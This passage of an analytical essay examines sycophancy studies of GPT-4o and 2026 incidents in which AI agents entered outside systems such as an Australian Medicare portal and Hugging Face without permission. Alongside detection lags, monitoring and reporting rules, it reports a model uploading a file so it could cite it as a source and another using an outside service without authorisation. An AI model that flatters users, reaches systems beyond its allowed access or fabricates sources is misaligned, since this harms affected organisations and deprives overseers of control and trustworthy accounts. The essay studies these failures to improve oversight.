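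*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery more directly. In its longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o over three weeks, or used no chatbot. People consistently rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the others. By the end, its users were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

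The people who gave these ratings had used the same chatbot a dozen times and still favoured the flattering version, so a rating given after repeated use does not necessarily reflect hindsight. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about the conversation they had just had, while Liang and colleagues told people how their decision had turned out before asking them again.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. In a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, 60% said the same, which suggests that people are rather quick to say they followed advice. Those who had received personal advice were no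 better off in the long run than the control group.

Developers have begun to publish research of this kind. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed close to 1,000 people for 28 days and analysed over three million conversations. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss harm to such a group. The paper came out around the time of the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI already knew how to run a four-week trial. It later admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

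In a shorter Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey. How useful and close the chatbot seemed changed mainly because people kept using it, not because it knew more about them. That is a good reason to study people for longer than one session, but five days is too short to find out whether the advice helped their relationships.

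Much longer studies have different problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, and followed up about a year later. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being through less contact with people. But only 439 users returned, and they had chosen to use the service themselves. People whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to chatbots for company. A developer would also have to wait a year for the results. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025, so a study that began with one version would have ended several versions later.

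### The chatbot, the user and the developer

A chatbot can give overconfident answers, a user can trust it too much, and a developer can be too sure that an update is safe. Each of these errors can occur without the others. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't have to sound confident, since the April update also validated people's doubts. A user who readily follows good advice isn't trusting the chatbot too much.

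| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test questions | The chatbot's answers, but not sycophancy |
| OpenAI's A/B test | Users' approval and habits |
| OpenAI's decision to release | The developer's confidence, without a number |
| False product claims in Liang and colleagues | The chatbot's answers |
| Purchases and ratings in Liang and colleagues | Users' trust, and whether it was justified |
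| Advice followed in Luettgau and colleagues | Users' trust, but not whether it was justified |
| Repeated ratings in Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues | Users' approval and attachment |

OpenAI mistakenly treated its users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them. The A/B test measured approval correctly, but it would have supported the release only if the answers users approved of were also the ones that helped them. The shopping experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly.

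None of this evidence measures calibration, because nobody asked users how likely they thought the advice was to work. This question would be easy to add to a study like that of Luettgau and colleagues, who already contacted people again after a few weeks.

OpenAI's own calibration is harder to judge. If its staff had correctly given each of the five updates a 98% chance of staying in use, the chance of withdrawing at least one would still have been about 10%, so the failure in April is only weak evidence that they were overconfident. At five updates a year, they would need 14 years to collect the 70 outcomes needed to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of safety, because an update that harmed people slowly without annoying them would count as a success.

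## AI agents that entered outside systems unnoticed

In 2026 several AI companies found that their own systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission, in some cases months earlier. The systems were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, and the companies were mostly training or testing them at the time. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but they don't see most of what agents do, so the detection lag (the time before a developer learns that something went wrong) can be much longer.

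| Developer and system entered | Date in 2026 | Who noticed first | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 11 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
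| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI: an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | Within minutes | Unknown | Late September |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |
| Unnamed developers: Indian organisations | Unknown | The developers | Unknown | Unknown | 15 October |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic. The May date for Google comes from a brief Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. OpenAI gives the date it discovered the Hugging Face intrusion in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The details of the 20 September case are allegations in a lawsuit.

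### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented. The portal publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time throughout, it took 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages released in November:

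| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office learns | 19 September | 4 |
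| Prime minister has told the public | 24 September | 5 |

Nearly two thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. That review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Like the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, OpenAI had the evidence in its own records long before anyone examined it.

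OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords. But in its late September statement, the company listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, so the email was unreliable despite the month's wait.

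Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low". A briefing for its minister on 18 September repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials. The agency might have given the same rating anyway, since it still had no sign that patients' records were involved. But an organisation that relies on a developer's account to judge its own risk can repeat the developer's mistakes.

Officials also had trouble deciding what counted as an intrusion. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the acting prime minister said that the agents' activity on three other government sites was normal access to public information. But OpenAI later said it was unclear how much of the information on one of them, a Victorian health reporting system, should have been accessible. Finding such an event sooner would not by itself settle whether the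 agent had done anything wrong.

### Intrusions the owners missed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

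OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began, but took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. Part of the reason is probably that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which is easier to notice than one agent reading a few files.

On 15 October, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory about AI agents that had read business records, including personal data, during research and evaluation. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the access. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*, every case came to light when the developer disclosed it after an internal review.

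CERT-In learned of these cases from the developers, so its sample is selective and doesn't show that organisations never notice such intrusions. An Indian company that caught an agent itself might have reported it as an ordinary hacker, or not reported it at all. We can't calculate the detection lags, because CERT-In named neither the developers nor the organisations, and news reports of the advisory give no dates for the intrusions.

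### Runs that someone was watching

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was closely monitoring its evaluations in July when agents misbehaved. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The news became public within about a week. On 5 August, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) covered unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

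The institute could report quickly because it was studying the agents' behaviour and had only 122 runs to examine. It also knew how many runs had gone well, a number that companies' incident reports rarely include. The incident rate was 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%.

Given these figures, a forecaster who gave each run a 1% chance of unauthorised action should have expected about one case. If the runs were independent, ten or more cases would occur less than once in a million such experiments. The runs probably weren't independent, since they used the same few models, but they would have to be very strongly correlated for the 1% estimate to be plausible.

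### Confidence without a probability

The companies' own incidents are better evidence of developers' confidence than of their calibration. Developers ran experimental models with fewer safeguards because they expected the test environments to contain them. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public these tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. But developers seldom publish a probability that an agent will escape its test environment, so their confidence usually can't be checked against how often agents escape.

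It also matters whether the probability is for one run or for a whole year's work. If each of n independent runs has a chance p of ending in an intrusion, the chance that none does is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of an intrusion, a billion runs should produce about 1,000 intrusions. For a 99% chance of no intrusions across those runs, the chance per run has to be below about one in 100 billion.

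According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. If all of them came from the billions of runs it reviewed, the known rate is below one in ten million. Judging by the known incidents, an engineer who gave each run a one-in-a-million chance of an incident would have been too pessimistic. If she had also been 99% sure that there would be no incidents that year, she would have been badly overconfident.

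The rate in the UK institute's runs was about a million times higher. Most training runs probably give an agent little reason to enter another organisation's system, so the average rate across all runs is a poor guide to the risk in a cybersecurity test. A useful forecast would cover one kind of run with one kind of model.

Risk ratings in words are even harder to check. Suppose a developer calls a risk "very low" in July and "low" in September. The July rating may have been right at the time if the developer raised it because its new model is more capable. But if the developer raised it after finding intrusions from April in a log review, the July rating was probably too low from the start. As with Cooke's "doubtful" weather forecasts, we can't tell how large the error was without numbers.

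### Warnings before July

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had some evidence that its agents were exceeding their instructions. In September it published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI found on 25 May that one model had used an outside service without authorisation while looking up earnings figures, and that another had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.

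The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what seems to be the same upload to October 2025. OpenAI therefore took at least almost seven months to discover it and nearly four more to publish it. No one appears to have been harmed, which may be why the upload attracted so little attention.

California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of this kind in the weeks before the attack. No court has tested the claim yet, and hindsight makes such signs look more obvious than they were. But seven weeks passed between the discoveries in May and the attack in July, which gave OpenAI time to check whether similar behaviour had gone further in other runs. It began its broad review of past runs only after the attack.

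ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it often waited until it could put several cases into one report. In the laboratory, people learned well from summaries of 200 answers, so a developer may also learn about its own record from a batch of incidents, but a batched report is much less useful to an organisation that needs to change its passwords immediately.

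### What shortened the lag

The Hugging Face attack came to light through an outside report, which led OpenAI to search its logs. That search led to the discovery in Australia. Anthropic also searched its records after the attack. Its head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*.

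OpenAI has since added live monitoring, which raises an alarm when a model in training makes unauthorised contact with the internet. OpenAI told the hearing that the monitoring had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI noticed the 20 September case within minutes, according to California's complaint, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

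The fall in detection time from 54 days to a few minutes probably reflects some real progress. But recent incidents in such a record will always seem to have short lags, because the ones with long lags haven't been found yet. A similar kind of censoring misleads people who count only settled forecasts.

Suppose agents enter outside systems ten times every month. Live monitoring catches five of these intrusions the next day, and log reviews find the other five after five months. Nothing changes all year. At the end of September, the developer's record looks like this:

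| Month of intrusion | Known intrusions per month | Average detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 10 | About 11 weeks |
| May to September | 5 | 1 day |

The developer could easily conclude that it had halved the number of intrusions and made detection almost immediate. To compare the months fairly, it should count only the intrusions it found within, say, 30 days of when they happened. It would then see no improvement, with five intrusions a month and a one-day detection lag throughout the year.

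OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). We will know more about the new monitoring once a later review covers the autumn logs as thoroughly as this one covered June's.

### Reporting duties

On 16 September OpenAI announced target times for publishing reports of model misbehaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that OpenAI aims to publish reports on simple cases within six business days and on those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect other organisations, have no fixed deadline. The slowest track therefore covers intrusions into outside systems, where the victims most need to know.

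A company can reasonably warn the victim long before it publishes a report. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting.

A legal reporting deadline that starts when an organisation notices an incident doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice. Indian organisations must already report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The organisations in CERT-In's advisory didn't notice, so the six-hour period never started. The same rule for developers would have removed almost all of the 29 days that OpenAI took to write to Services Australia after noticing, but none of the 54 days before it noticed.

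Such a rule could even discourage developers from searching their logs, because a company that doesn't search them won't discover anything it has to report. A duty to report therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor. CERT-In recommends that developers do both, but its recommendations to them aren't binding.

When an intrusion is discovered late, the affected organisation may already have deleted the logs it needs to investigate, even if it followed CERT-In's advice to keep them for at least 180 days. OpenAI took longer than that to find the upload from October 2025, and its current review could uncover intrusions almost a year old. Without its logs, an organisation would depend on the developer's account. For this reason, Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* argues that a notice should state what the agent reached, when, what evidence the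 developer has kept and what remains uncertain.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The table at the start of this section lists only incidents that somebody detected and made public. California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly reported 27 by 16 November, when the state filed its lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In September, Axios reported that top AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Many of these may turn out to be harmless.

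Developers can estimate how many intrusions they have missed by comparing two independent searches of the same runs. Suppose live monitoring finds 20 intrusions, a separate log review finds 30, and ten appear in both. The log review found half of the 20 that monitoring caught. If it also found half of all the intrusions, there were about 60. The two searches together found 40 distinct intrusions, so about 20 remain undiscovered. If both searches look for the same warning signs, they will find too many of the same intrusions, and the estimate will be too low.

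Outside evaluators could do the second search. Inc. Russia reported in November that OpenAI was starting a pilot programme to give four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by models. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, so its findings may not apply to others. OpenAI can also withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

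Evaluators would do better to concentrate on the riskiest kinds of run, such as cybersecurity tests with internet access, because reading a random sample can't rule out rare intrusions. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and found no intrusions, they could be 95% sure the rate was below about one in 1,000, which would still allow a million intrusions in a billion runs.

They could also plant harmless imitation intrusions in the logs and count how many the developer's monitors catch. If staff first estimated the probability of catching each one, they could compare their estimates with the results the same day. About 70 independent tests would again be enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, but the results would apply only to the kinds of intrusion that someone had thought to imitate.
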